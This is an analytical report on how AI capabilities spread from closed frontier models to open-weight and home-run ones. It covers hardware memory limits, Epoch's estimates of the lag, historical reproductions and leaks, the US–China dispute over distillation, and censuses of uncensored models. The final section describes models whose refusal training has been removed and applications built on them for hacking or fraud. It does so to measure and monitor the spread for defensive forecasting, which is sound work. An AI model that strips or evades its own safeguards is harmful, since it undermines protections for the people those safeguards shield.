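Memory is the main constraint on date 3, when a capability reaches ordinary home hardware, because a processor generates text very slowly if it has to fetch parameters from slower storage. On a gaming computer, this usually means the whole model has to fit in the graphics card's own memory.

### What fits on a gaming card

A short formula gives the memory that the parameters need:

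memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 40 billion parameters needs about 20 gigabytes of memory if each parameter is stored in four bits. It fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500 in August 2025. Kimi K3, at 1.4 terabytes, would need 44 of these cards.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula's estimate because compressed formats keep some parameters at higher precision. In August 2026, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. At four bits, it should take up 13.5 gigabytes, but the four-bit version that Willison (2026) tried in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* took up 17 gigabytes.

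The card must also hold a cache of intermediate results, which grows with the number of tokens the model can take into account at once (its context length). Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 gigabytes for supporting software, so a 40-billion-parameter model only just fits on the 32-gigabyte card. But reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, could average 20,000 tokens per answer in 2025. A cache for that many tokens takes about 16 gigabytes, so the largest model that fits has around 25 billion parameters.

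These allowances go out of date quickly. Willison found that Qwen 3.8 used up a context of 8,192 tokens just thinking about mundane problems, so he raised the limit to 262,144. Under Epoch's assumptions, the cache alone would then need over 200 gigabytes, more memory than either of his machines has. Qwen 3.8 evidently stores much less per token than the Llama-style design Epoch assumed, so anyone who uses a size limit to estimate when a capability will run on a home computer has to recalculate that limit for new designs.

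Mixture-of-experts models make parameter counts harder to interpret. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Their speed depends mostly on the parameters in use, but their memory needs depend on the total, because the next token may use different experts. Qwen4 35B A3B, released on 4 December 2026 according to Mikael (2026) in *Local LLM Development is here?*, has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. It needs at least 17.5 gigabytes at four bits, though it does about as much computation per token as a 3-billion-parameter model. The gain in speed comes with lower quality. Migdał (2026), in *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, recommended the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6, which uses all its parameters for every token, over the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version because it was more capable,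 though slower.

Users can run larger models by compressing them further or by keeping some parameters in the computer's ordinary memory. Epoch AI expects that accepting the resulting loss of quality or speed would shorten the measured lag only modestly. At one bit per parameter, Qwen 3.8 27B would need about 3.4 gigabytes, which would fit on many phones. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes a test of a one-bit version, which ran but was so degraded that the author called the result "brain damage". The original model's test scores therefore don't apply to a heavily compressed version.

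### Epoch's estimate of the lag

The best systematic estimate of how far models on home hardware lag behind the frontier is Epoch AI's August 2025 study. Epoch compared about forty small open-weight models with about two dozen leading closed ones, from GPT-4 in June 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. The small models had to fit on the best gaming card of their time at four bits per parameter. Epoch set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090. For each of four measures, it fitted a straight line to the best scores over time for each group, then calculated the gap between the two lines in months.

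| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the two tests above | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes on which of two answers is better | 12.4 months |

Epoch summarised this as 6 to 12 months. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, seven months after the release of OpenAI's o1, the first closed model in the data to reach that level. Open-weight models of any size trailed by about three and a half months at the time, so date 3 seems to have followed date 2 by roughly three to nine months, although the two estimates used different tests.

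Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The table is consistent with that warning, since the longest lag comes from the only measure based on users' own requests, though users' votes also reflect taste. The three shorter lags are partly based on the same questions.

On LM Arena, the small models gained 125 rating points a year and the frontier gained 80, so the gap seemed to be narrowing. Part of the small models' gain came from hardware, because the size limit rose by more than 40% when the new card came out. A study using the same card for every year would show more clearly how fast small models improve, but it would leave out capabilities that reach homes because people buy better machines.

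### Small models in 2026

More recent evidence comes mostly from individual users, and it is hard to use to estimate the lag in months. Qwen 3.8 27B scores higher on Alibaba's own benchmarks than Qwen 3.7-Plus, a closed model that was among the company's strongest three months earlier, in May. But that comparison covers only one company's models, and Qwen 3.7-Plus was not a frontier model.

Migdał called Qwen 3.6 27B the first local model that made sense as a general intelligence. In one favourite test, writing under strict constraints, it did things that had required OpenAI's very expensive GPT-4.5 a year before. TerminalBytes describes leaving Qwen 3.8 27B running for ten days to summarise news feeds and file scanned documents, and trusting it to do such chores unattended.

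*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) objects to claims that small Qwen models come close to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Ellis runs a small software business and bought a professional graphics card for local models, which paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis would not trust the models unsupervised because they got stuck in endless loops and made things up, especially when compressed to fit a consumer card. This is a serious problem for dating when a capability reaches home computers, because most people can run only the heavily compressed version.

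These users were mostly using the models for different tasks, so their verdicts are compatible. A small model may be a year or less behind on short questions and much further behind on long unsupervised tasks. The cyber tests of Kimi K3 can't show how far behind home models are, because that model is too large for any gaming card. A government worried about hacking would need to run the same tests on models of around 30 billion parameters, in the compressed form people use at home.

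### Why the lag shrinks and why it persists

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of making AI training more efficient. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i invested in computing power for training:

p = f(i)

As chips and training methods improve, a given level of performance requires less investment, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given investment also produces better performance, which they call the performance effect. More people can therefore reach capabilities that were once at the frontier, but the largest investors also advance and usually find new capabilities first.

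Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling by a factor of about 3.8 each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about three and a half years to train a model as good as the leader's current one (ln 100 ÷ ln 3.8 ≈ 3.5). That is much longer than Epoch's 6 to 12 months. Language models may well improve at a different rate, but home users also don't have to train anything, because well-funded companies train the small models and give them away. Pilz and colleagues treat such releases as a separate and irreversible way for capabilities to spread.

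The same two effects apply when the fixed budget is a graphics card's memory instead of money. Models with 30 billion parameters improve every year, and reaching a given score takes fewer parameters. The leading laboratories also keep improving their far larger models, so the lag can stay at nine months indefinitely while one capability after another reaches home computers. The lag closes fully only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

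Pilz and colleagues conclude that the time between when a large developer discovers a dangerous capability and when it spreads is valuable for defence. A developer with a stronger model could find software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work less well in biotechnology, where attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

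Distillation can shorten the lag considerably. In September 2024 Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of this model trained on the outputs of its much larger R1, and this version scored 62%. That equalled the score of a version of OpenAI's o1-mini from the previous September, so the lag was a little over four months. By May 2025 another distilled model scored 61% with about 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many. These are scores on a single benchmark, and distillation may improve them more than it improves general ability.

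Cheaper memory would also help, but memory became scarce in 2026. Best Practice AI's *AI Intelligence Brief* (2026) reported in June that Apple had raised MacBook and iPad prices by 20% because of supply pressures. Better small models can still bring date 3 forward for people who already own a suitable machine, but higher prices keep others from buying one.

The price of using AI models online has fallen much faster than the price of computers. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that the price fell about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 a question with an OpenAI model from January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by a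 factor of 75 a year, and slow to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

Only some of the fall in AI prices helps people who run models at home. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall by a factor of about 3 a year. Even that overstates the benefit at home, because mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation per token but not the memory needed to hold the whole model.

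Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. Both trends delay date 3. The flagship models that first show a new capability are many times too large for gaming cards, and long tasks are slow on modest machines. When Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it generated about 25,500 tokens in 21 minutes, or 20 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) would need about 14 hours to generate a million tokens. A capability can therefore reach home computers for short answers well before it does for long projects.

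### Renting instead of owning

Whether a model runs on home hardware is a poor test of whether someone with a modest budget can use it. A person can rent a server in a data centre by the hour, install an open-weight model and change it freely. Eight cards with 192 gigabytes of memory each have 1.54 terabytes in total, just enough for Kimi K3 at four bits. If each card cost $4 an hour, renting all eight for five hours would cost $160. The user needs some technical skill, but doesn't have to wait for a model small enough to run at home.

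Hosted access is easier still. Companies such as Fireworks run open-weight models on their own machines and sell the output by the token. By August 2026 Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues put that at twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. Prices can be very low, as AISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro showed.

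These routes differ in who controls how the model is used. A hosting company can supervise its customers much as the developer of a closed model can, although a customer who is turned away may find a less careful host. A company that rents out servers usually sees who is paying but not what the model writes. On a home computer, nobody else needs to know that the model is running. Date 3 therefore matters most for people who want to avoid a payment record or outside supervision, or who can't buy access where they live. A well-funded criminal group may have the capability within days of date 2.

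### A procedure for dating the step

A monitoring team first has to choose a test, a pass mark and a reference computer, and keep them fixed. For example, it could require a 32-gigabyte gaming card, a context of at least 32,000 tokens and a speed of at least 10 tokens a second. It can later track results on a newer card as a separate series, so that a hardware upgrade doesn't look like progress in small models. Three community measurements help narrow down the date when a model first passes the test on the reference computer.

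| Measurement | What it helps to date | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-run files | The earliest day on which people could install the model | The first file may be faulty or too degraded to pass the test, and volunteers also package models that no home computer can hold |
| Reported speeds | The day on which someone shows the model running at a practical pace | Enthusiasts own unusually powerful machines and may use short prompts or leave out the context length |
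| Downloads | The period in which interest spreads beyond the first users | Automated systems download repeatedly, which widens the mismatch between downloads and use |

For Qwen 3.8 27B, the first two measurements give similar dates. Alibaba released the weights on 14 August 2026, Willison was using a ready-to-run file by 16 August, and TerminalBytes published timed runs on 27 August. But Willison used a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory and a specialised Nvidia machine, and TerminalBytes used a high-end Mac. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* covers the gaming card and found that software bottlenecks limited performance even with enough memory. An update to a program such as llama.cpp can remove a bottleneck and make a model practical at home weeks after its release, with no new model file to mark the change.

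The team should therefore use files and speed reports to decide which models to test, then run the chosen test on the compressed version itself. Date 3 is the first day a file that passes was available and ran fast enough on the reference computer. The recognition date is the day the team gets the result, and the team should record both dates. It should also record when a hosting company first offered an open-weight model that passes, because that is when the capability became available to many users.

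## Dating past reproductions of closed systems

Since 2019, outsiders have copied or matched closed language models often enough to give some evidence on how date 2 comes about and whether anyone could have predicted it. A reproduction is a system from someone other than the original developer that does much the same thing. People have made reproductions by following the developer's published method, by distilling the original (training on its outputs), by obtaining its leaked weights, and by independently training a system that reaches a similar level. Many projects combine two of these four routes.

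### Working from a published method

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce false news. Larger versions followed in stages until November, when OpenAI released the full model with 1.5 billion parameters. A paper described the design, but OpenAI withheld the training code and data. Holding back the full model could therefore delay misuse only if outsiders found it hard to rebuild.

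Hobbyist activity was visible almost at once. On 3 March, 17 days after the announcement, nshepperd (2019) started *gpt-2*, a modified copy of OpenAI's public code for fine-tuning the small version. Other users have since copied it 443 times. At about the same time, sharemywin asked users of the programmers' forum Hacker News to price a full reproduction in *How much would it cost to replicate GPT-2's model?* The thread attracted little attention, but it shows that people were already working out what the hardware would cost.

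Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced a full-size copy of GPT-2 in early June. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019) describes about 200 hours of work and €600–800 of Leahy's own money, with Google lending the processors for free. Leahy promised to release the model on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. OpenAI then helped test it, and it was far weaker than the original. On one standard test, OpenAI's model had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's had 109.47 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). In *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019), Leahy admitted judging the model by its hardware and code without measuring its strength, and decided not to release it.

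The first credible reproduction came on 22 August from two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language modelling. *OpenGPT-2* describes how Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues adapted the code of another published model, rebuilt the training data from links that Reddit users had upvoted, and reached perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. They valued the computing at about $50,000. Google supplied it as free credits, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. Anyone could download the result 75 days before OpenAI released its full model.

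An observer who took Leahy's post as a signal would have had about eleven weeks of lead time. The post was wrong about the model's quality, but it correctly showed that a student could borrow enough processors to train one, which was more useful to know.

GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was much harder to reproduce. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study from late 2022, Ben Cottier counted a model as a replica if it used the same design and scored within 2% of the original. Meta's OPT-175B was the first deliberate attempt to succeed, after 23 months, and it only just qualified. Cottier estimated that Meta spent $6 million on computing, including trial runs, with a core team of 11. OpenAI had spent about $49 million with a core team of 25.

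Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers it approved. BLOOM, a broadly similar model that anyone could download, appeared some weeks later. But Cottier was 90% confident that, as of mid-November 2022, no freely downloadable model was clearly better than GPT-3. Date 2 for GPT-3 therefore fell in 2022 or later, depending on how strict the test is.

Leahy and others founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group, in 2020 to build an open GPT-3. They worked largely in public, on donated computing power. Their biggest model of the period had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier attributed the shortfall mainly to the cost of computing and then to a shortage of experienced engineers. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only about two weeks. Someone watching EleutherAI would have seen nearly two years of public signals about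 a reproduction that never reached full size, but little sign of Meta's full-size model.

Training costs eventually fall far enough for hobbyists. Willison (2026) reported that in January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that beat the full GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests, using three hours of rented processors at a cost of $73. Training the original had cost about $43,000, so the price had fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. If the cost of training GPT-3's class of model fell at the same rate, Meta's final training run, which Cottier put at $1.7 million in 2022, would cost $1,000 in about eight years (ln 1,700 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 8.1).

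A reproduction can be partial. *Part 1* (2020), by a student about to start university, describes reaching a perplexity of 21 with the smallest GPT-2, worse than OpenAI's 17. *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) reports matching the same model on one benchmark but not on two other measures.

DeepSeek's R1 led to much faster copying. Outsiders wanted to reproduce its training method, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards correct answers. They didn't need to reproduce R1 to have its abilities, because it was open-weight. OpenAI had kept its own method for training such reasoning models secret, but DeepSeek described its method on 20 January 2025. By 24 January, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TinyZero*, had made a version of it work on a small Qwen model using two processors.

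The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* overstated what the Berkeley group had done. The group's model learned one number puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek spent $294,000 on the same stage of training, about ten thousand times the Berkeley group's $30, and some $6 million on the underlying model. Broader copies took longer, but by May 2025 *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* surveyed many replication studies, some with performance comparable to DeepSeek's models.

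### Leaked weights and cheap imitation

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and again limited the weights to approved researchers. A week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta had reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, so GPT-3 had reached date 2 by then at the latest, 33 months after GPT-3 was announced. Date 3 followed within another week, when the first version of llama.cpp ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. The forum r/LocalLLaMA also started in March 2023.

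On 13 March researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca. They had used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them. The examples cost under $500 and the training under $100. In a blind comparison, five of the project's own authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Given who the judges were and that most requests were short, the result shows that Alpaca could imitate a helpful assistant, but it is much weaker evidence that Alpaca knew as much or could reason as well as OpenAI's model.

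Researchers soon applied the same technique to harder skills. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a large Qwen model on 10,750 bilingual examples. Their paper appeared in November 2024, two months after o1-preview and two months before R1. It also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

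### Matching a system whose method is secret

OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025. Engineers at Hugging Face gave themselves 24 hours to build an open version and published it on 4 February. Their version scored 55% on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and several steps of work, compared with 67% for OpenAI's. They rebuilt the software around the model but did not train a model themselves. They used OpenAI's o1 through OpenAI's service, so OpenAI could still have cut off their access.

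Companies that train their own models take months to match closed systems. Cloutier and colleagues ran four benchmarks of long tasks such as coding and web search, and found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. Neither company set out to build a replica, and both may have had help from distillation, but their models were typical of reproductions by 2026.

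### The cases side by side

| Original | Reproduction and its makers | Time taken | Main route | Cost | Quality | Public signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb 2019 | OpenGPT-2, two students at Brown, Aug 2019 | 6 months | Published method | $50,000 of donated computing | Similar on most datasets | Yes, for over five months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, Meta, May 2022 | 23 months | Published method | About $6 million | About 2% less accurate | Yes, but of EleutherAI's attempt |
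| LLaMA, Feb 2023 | The same weights, unknown leaker, Mar 2023 | 1 week | Leak | Almost nothing | Identical | None known |
| text-davinci-003, Nov 2022 | Alpaca, Stanford, Mar 2023 | 3.5 months | Distillation | Under $600 | Level on short requests | None known |
| R1's training method, Jan 2025 | TinyZero, Berkeley, Jan 2025 | 4 days | Published method | Under $30 | One number puzzle | None known |
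| Deep Research, Feb 2025 | Open Deep Research, Hugging Face, Feb 2025 | 2 days | Independent work, with a closed model inside | Undisclosed | 55% against 67% | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | Kimi K2.6, Moonshot, Apr 2026 | 4.8 months | Independent training, perhaps with distillation | Undisclosed | Higher on four benchmarks | None documented |
| GPT-5.2, Dec 2025 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai, June 2026 | 6 months | Independent training, perhaps with distillation | Undisclosed | Higher on the same four | None documented |

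People who work from a published method leave the most traces in advance because they have to ask others for advice, data and the use of their processors. These traces show that someone is trying to reproduce a system, but EleutherAI's case shows that they can be a poor guide to who will succeed. Since 2025, the small projects have also finished so quickly that the advance warning hardly matters.

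An observer who knows that many people hold a model's weights can infer that a leak is likely, but can't predict when it will happen.

Distillation gives advance warning, but mostly to the closed model's developer, who can see the requests used to collect its outputs. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. The closed developers' logs are therefore the best leading indicator for distillation, and hobbyist forums add little. Reuters did find public evidence in patents, recruitment notices and academic papers, although papers usually appear after the training.

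Independent training gives almost as little public warning. A company has commercial reasons to keep a training run secret until shortly before release, when code that adds support for the model to community tools may reveal it.

The record supports fairly well the common view that funded groups reproduce a closed system's full capability after others reproduce its methods at small scale. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai account for three of the table's full-capability matches, and Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group or very small company had built a model comparable to GPT-3 alone within two years of its release. Doctoral researchers and a company's engineers ran the two fastest projects, and neither group fits the ordinary sense of "hobbyist", although hobbyists are commonly credited with reproducing methods at small scale within days or weeks. The hobbyists in the record,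 Leahy and the EleutherAI volunteers, took months or years and fell short.

OpenGPT-2 is the clearest exception to the rule about funded groups, because students matched the full capability before any company released it. The LLaMA leak is another, since it took neither money nor skill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a case from biology in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information. In each exception, either a grant could cover the expensive part or someone else had already done it. This suggests checking what a new capability would cost to train from scratch, and whether an open-weight model already covers most of that cost.

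These cases weigh against the idea that hobbyist reproductions warn of date 2. Amateurs' public attempts came before a full match only for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both matches are more than four years old, and EleutherAI's attempt gave no useful clue to when Meta would succeed. The table probably also makes reproductions look like better warnings than they are, because people remember successes and abandoned attempts leave few records.

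### The dispute over distillation

If companies now produce most of the matches, the lag depends on how those companies keep up. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). It said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, often through resellers that hide who is sending the requests. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

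The accusation was not new. Just Security notes that Microsoft researchers saw people with suspected links to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service as early as 2024. But the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek could have used GPT-5's outputs for a later update of V3, though that would still fall outside the stated period. The list is therefore poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

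Chinese officials replied the next day. The foreign ministry's spokesperson called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry instead described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, the state-run Global Times reported (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had already said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

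Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation of American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The practice is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. The dispute is less about these facts than about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

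Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis is the most careful attempt at an answer. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI examined whether followers can make up a disadvantage of that size. A technique helps them catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leader.

By that standard, inventing better methods doesn't help much, because the leaders have more computing power for experiments and can pay more for talent. Copying the leaders' methods is useful, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. But leaders also get ideas from followers, and a company that learned a secret on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

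Distillation favours followers more clearly. Epoch tentatively estimates that it can cut the computing power needed by a factor of several, though probably not ten. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion from Claude. The billions of tokens that the agencies allege were collected would therefore be enough to matter.

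Epoch also describes several limits of distillation. It can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, and small models absorb less from it. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs scored 29% on a mathematics competition, compared with 73% for the 32-billion version and 80% for R1. Distilled models may also do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Cloutier and colleagues saw something similar with Kimi K3, which can score above Fable 5 on their benchmarks, though they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work.

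Nathan Lambert, who helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, leans more sceptical. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expected a steady lag of six to nine months and thought distillation was becoming less relevant as reinforcement learning grew. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), a later post from his newsletter, predicts that changes in access to distillation won't decide the balance and that funding matters more.

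Distillation has probably shortened the lag, perhaps by a lot on the benchmarks people measure, but nobody has shown that the Chinese companies would fall far behind without it. The agencies published evidence of how much data the companies took, but very little about how much that data improved their models.

### Whether past lags predict future ones

Past lags are a guide to future ones only if followers keep catching up in the same way. Suppose they depended completely on distillation. They could not begin until the closed model was available to query, so the lag would have two parts:

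lag = wait for access + time to collect outputs and train on them

Followers who needed four months to collect a model's outputs and train on them would match it four months after its announcement if the developer sold it from the first day, and ten months after if the developer held it back for six. Followers who relied on their own research would take about as long in either case. A forecaster who has only seen models that went on sale immediately can't tell which method followers used, because both produce the same record.

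That matters now because developers have begun to hold their strongest models back. Z.ai had little chance to distil Claude Mythos Preview, which only trusted defenders could use, yet GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks five months later. This is weak evidence that followers don't need the leader's outputs, because a rival was selling a comparable model. GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in cyber skills, and the US agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from it by mid-2026.

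Cloutier and colleagues date Fable 5's release to early June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July. If the agencies are right that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs, it did so in less than two months, presumably late in K3's development. In that case, a follower's pace may depend mostly on its own training, with distillation adding a final improvement. Developers of closed systems could then prevent distillation without stopping the follower.

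American policy aims to limit both distillation and access to chips. In April the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not last as developers get better at detecting distillation. The September advisory recommends sharing intelligence about suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers they receive. In November Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. If these measures work, forecasts based on lags from 2025 and early 2026 will underestimate future lags.

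Other evidence points the opposite way. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras, each of which began when a closed laboratory introduced a new kind of model. They find that the time open models took to match the first model of each era roughly halved from one era to the next. This lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models and about five or six months for agents. The trend covers only three eras, and training time limits how much shorter the lag can get. The lag is also measured from when a new kind of model first exists, so it can't be used to predict when the next breakthrough will come.

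Funding could break the pattern even if access to models and chips stayed the same. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight companies to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. Moonshot and DeepSeek showed no such trouble when they raised money in the summer. Companies can also stop publishing weights. Epoch notes that Meta has moved away from open releases and that Alibaba has shown signs of doing so. A closed model from either company would extend the open-weight lag even if that company had caught up with the frontier.

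For a model already on sale, the recent lag of four to seven months is still a reasonable starting point. A forecaster should keep a separate record for capabilities that no company sells yet, measuring the lag both from the announcement and from the first public sale of a comparable model. If open-weight matches consistently appear about the same time after the sale, but the time since the announcement varies widely, the speed of reproduction probably depends on access to outputs.

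## Counting models whose safety training has been removed

An open-weight model that matches a closed one will usually still refuse many harmful requests until someone trains it further or edits its parameters to remove the refusals. People often publish these uncensored versions, and the uploads are among the easiest traces of hobbyist activity to count. Researchers have made three large censuses of them, which can test part of the hypothesis about date 4, that uploads rise before people start using a capability outside the developer's control.

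### From search results to a total

10a Labs published the most recent census in September 2026. It covers repositories (pages that usually hold the files of one model) created on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team searched for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that do so only in context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also collected everything from 15 accounts it already knew to be prolific. This produced 17,727 candidates, which OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted into five categories.

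| Category | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for malicious training | 178 |
| False positives | 5,367 |

Removing the false positives left 12,360 relevant repositories, so a plain keyword count would have been 43% too high. The corrected total is still a poor count of distinct models, because two thirds of the repositories are compressed copies.

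To find software that uses these models, the team then searched GitHub for model names, application-related terms and topic tags, and found 44,705 candidates. Of these, 1,643 were applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. 10a Labs classed 411 of those applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the safeguards being absent.

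Nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgement, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how large the errors could be in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They tested two simple methods on 2,436 models with known labels, half of them uncensored. Keyword matching was right 74% of the time, and a language model that read each model's description was right 85% of the time. GPT-5 is stronger than the Llama model they used, so the 10a Labs classifier probably did better.

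Even a small error rate would matter on GitHub, where fewer than 4% of the candidates were relevant. If the classifier accepted 1% of the roughly 43,000 irrelevant ones, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would be mistakes.

The 25% figure also depends on what counts as malicious. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 1,045 GitHub repositories. They found 229 applications built on uncensored models and classed only 14 of these, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for explicit or offensive role-play and storytelling, not hacking. The two searches took place at different times, but different definitions probably also explain part of the gap between 6% and 25%. Neither figure shows how many applications have harmed anyone. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each, so many may have hardly any users.

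### Producers, repackagers and application builders

An uncensored model typically passes from the producer who altered it to a repackager, and then to an application builder, who connects a repackaged copy to a chatbot, security tool or other program. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers on Hugging Face. Only 24% of the producers also repackage models.

Production is spread widely, and 61% of producers published only one model. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all compressed copies. Repackagers made an average of 2.4 copies of each original, but they made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model. Without that producer, the average falls to 1.9.

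This concentration makes the middle of the chain easy to watch, because an observer who follows three accounts will see about half of the new copies. It also means that losing one account can remove many copies from the record. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three, which had published 936 copies, so anyone who repeats the census will find fewer models for the same months than 10a Labs did, and growth since then will look steeper than it was.

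Repackagers also don't choose models only for their lack of safeguards. One of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, and only 6% of them are uncensored. The largest account takes requests in public and has had roughly 3,000 discussions with users. Those requests could be a better signal than the copies, because a request shows that somebody wants a particular model before the copy exists. 10a Labs did not test whether requests predict anything.

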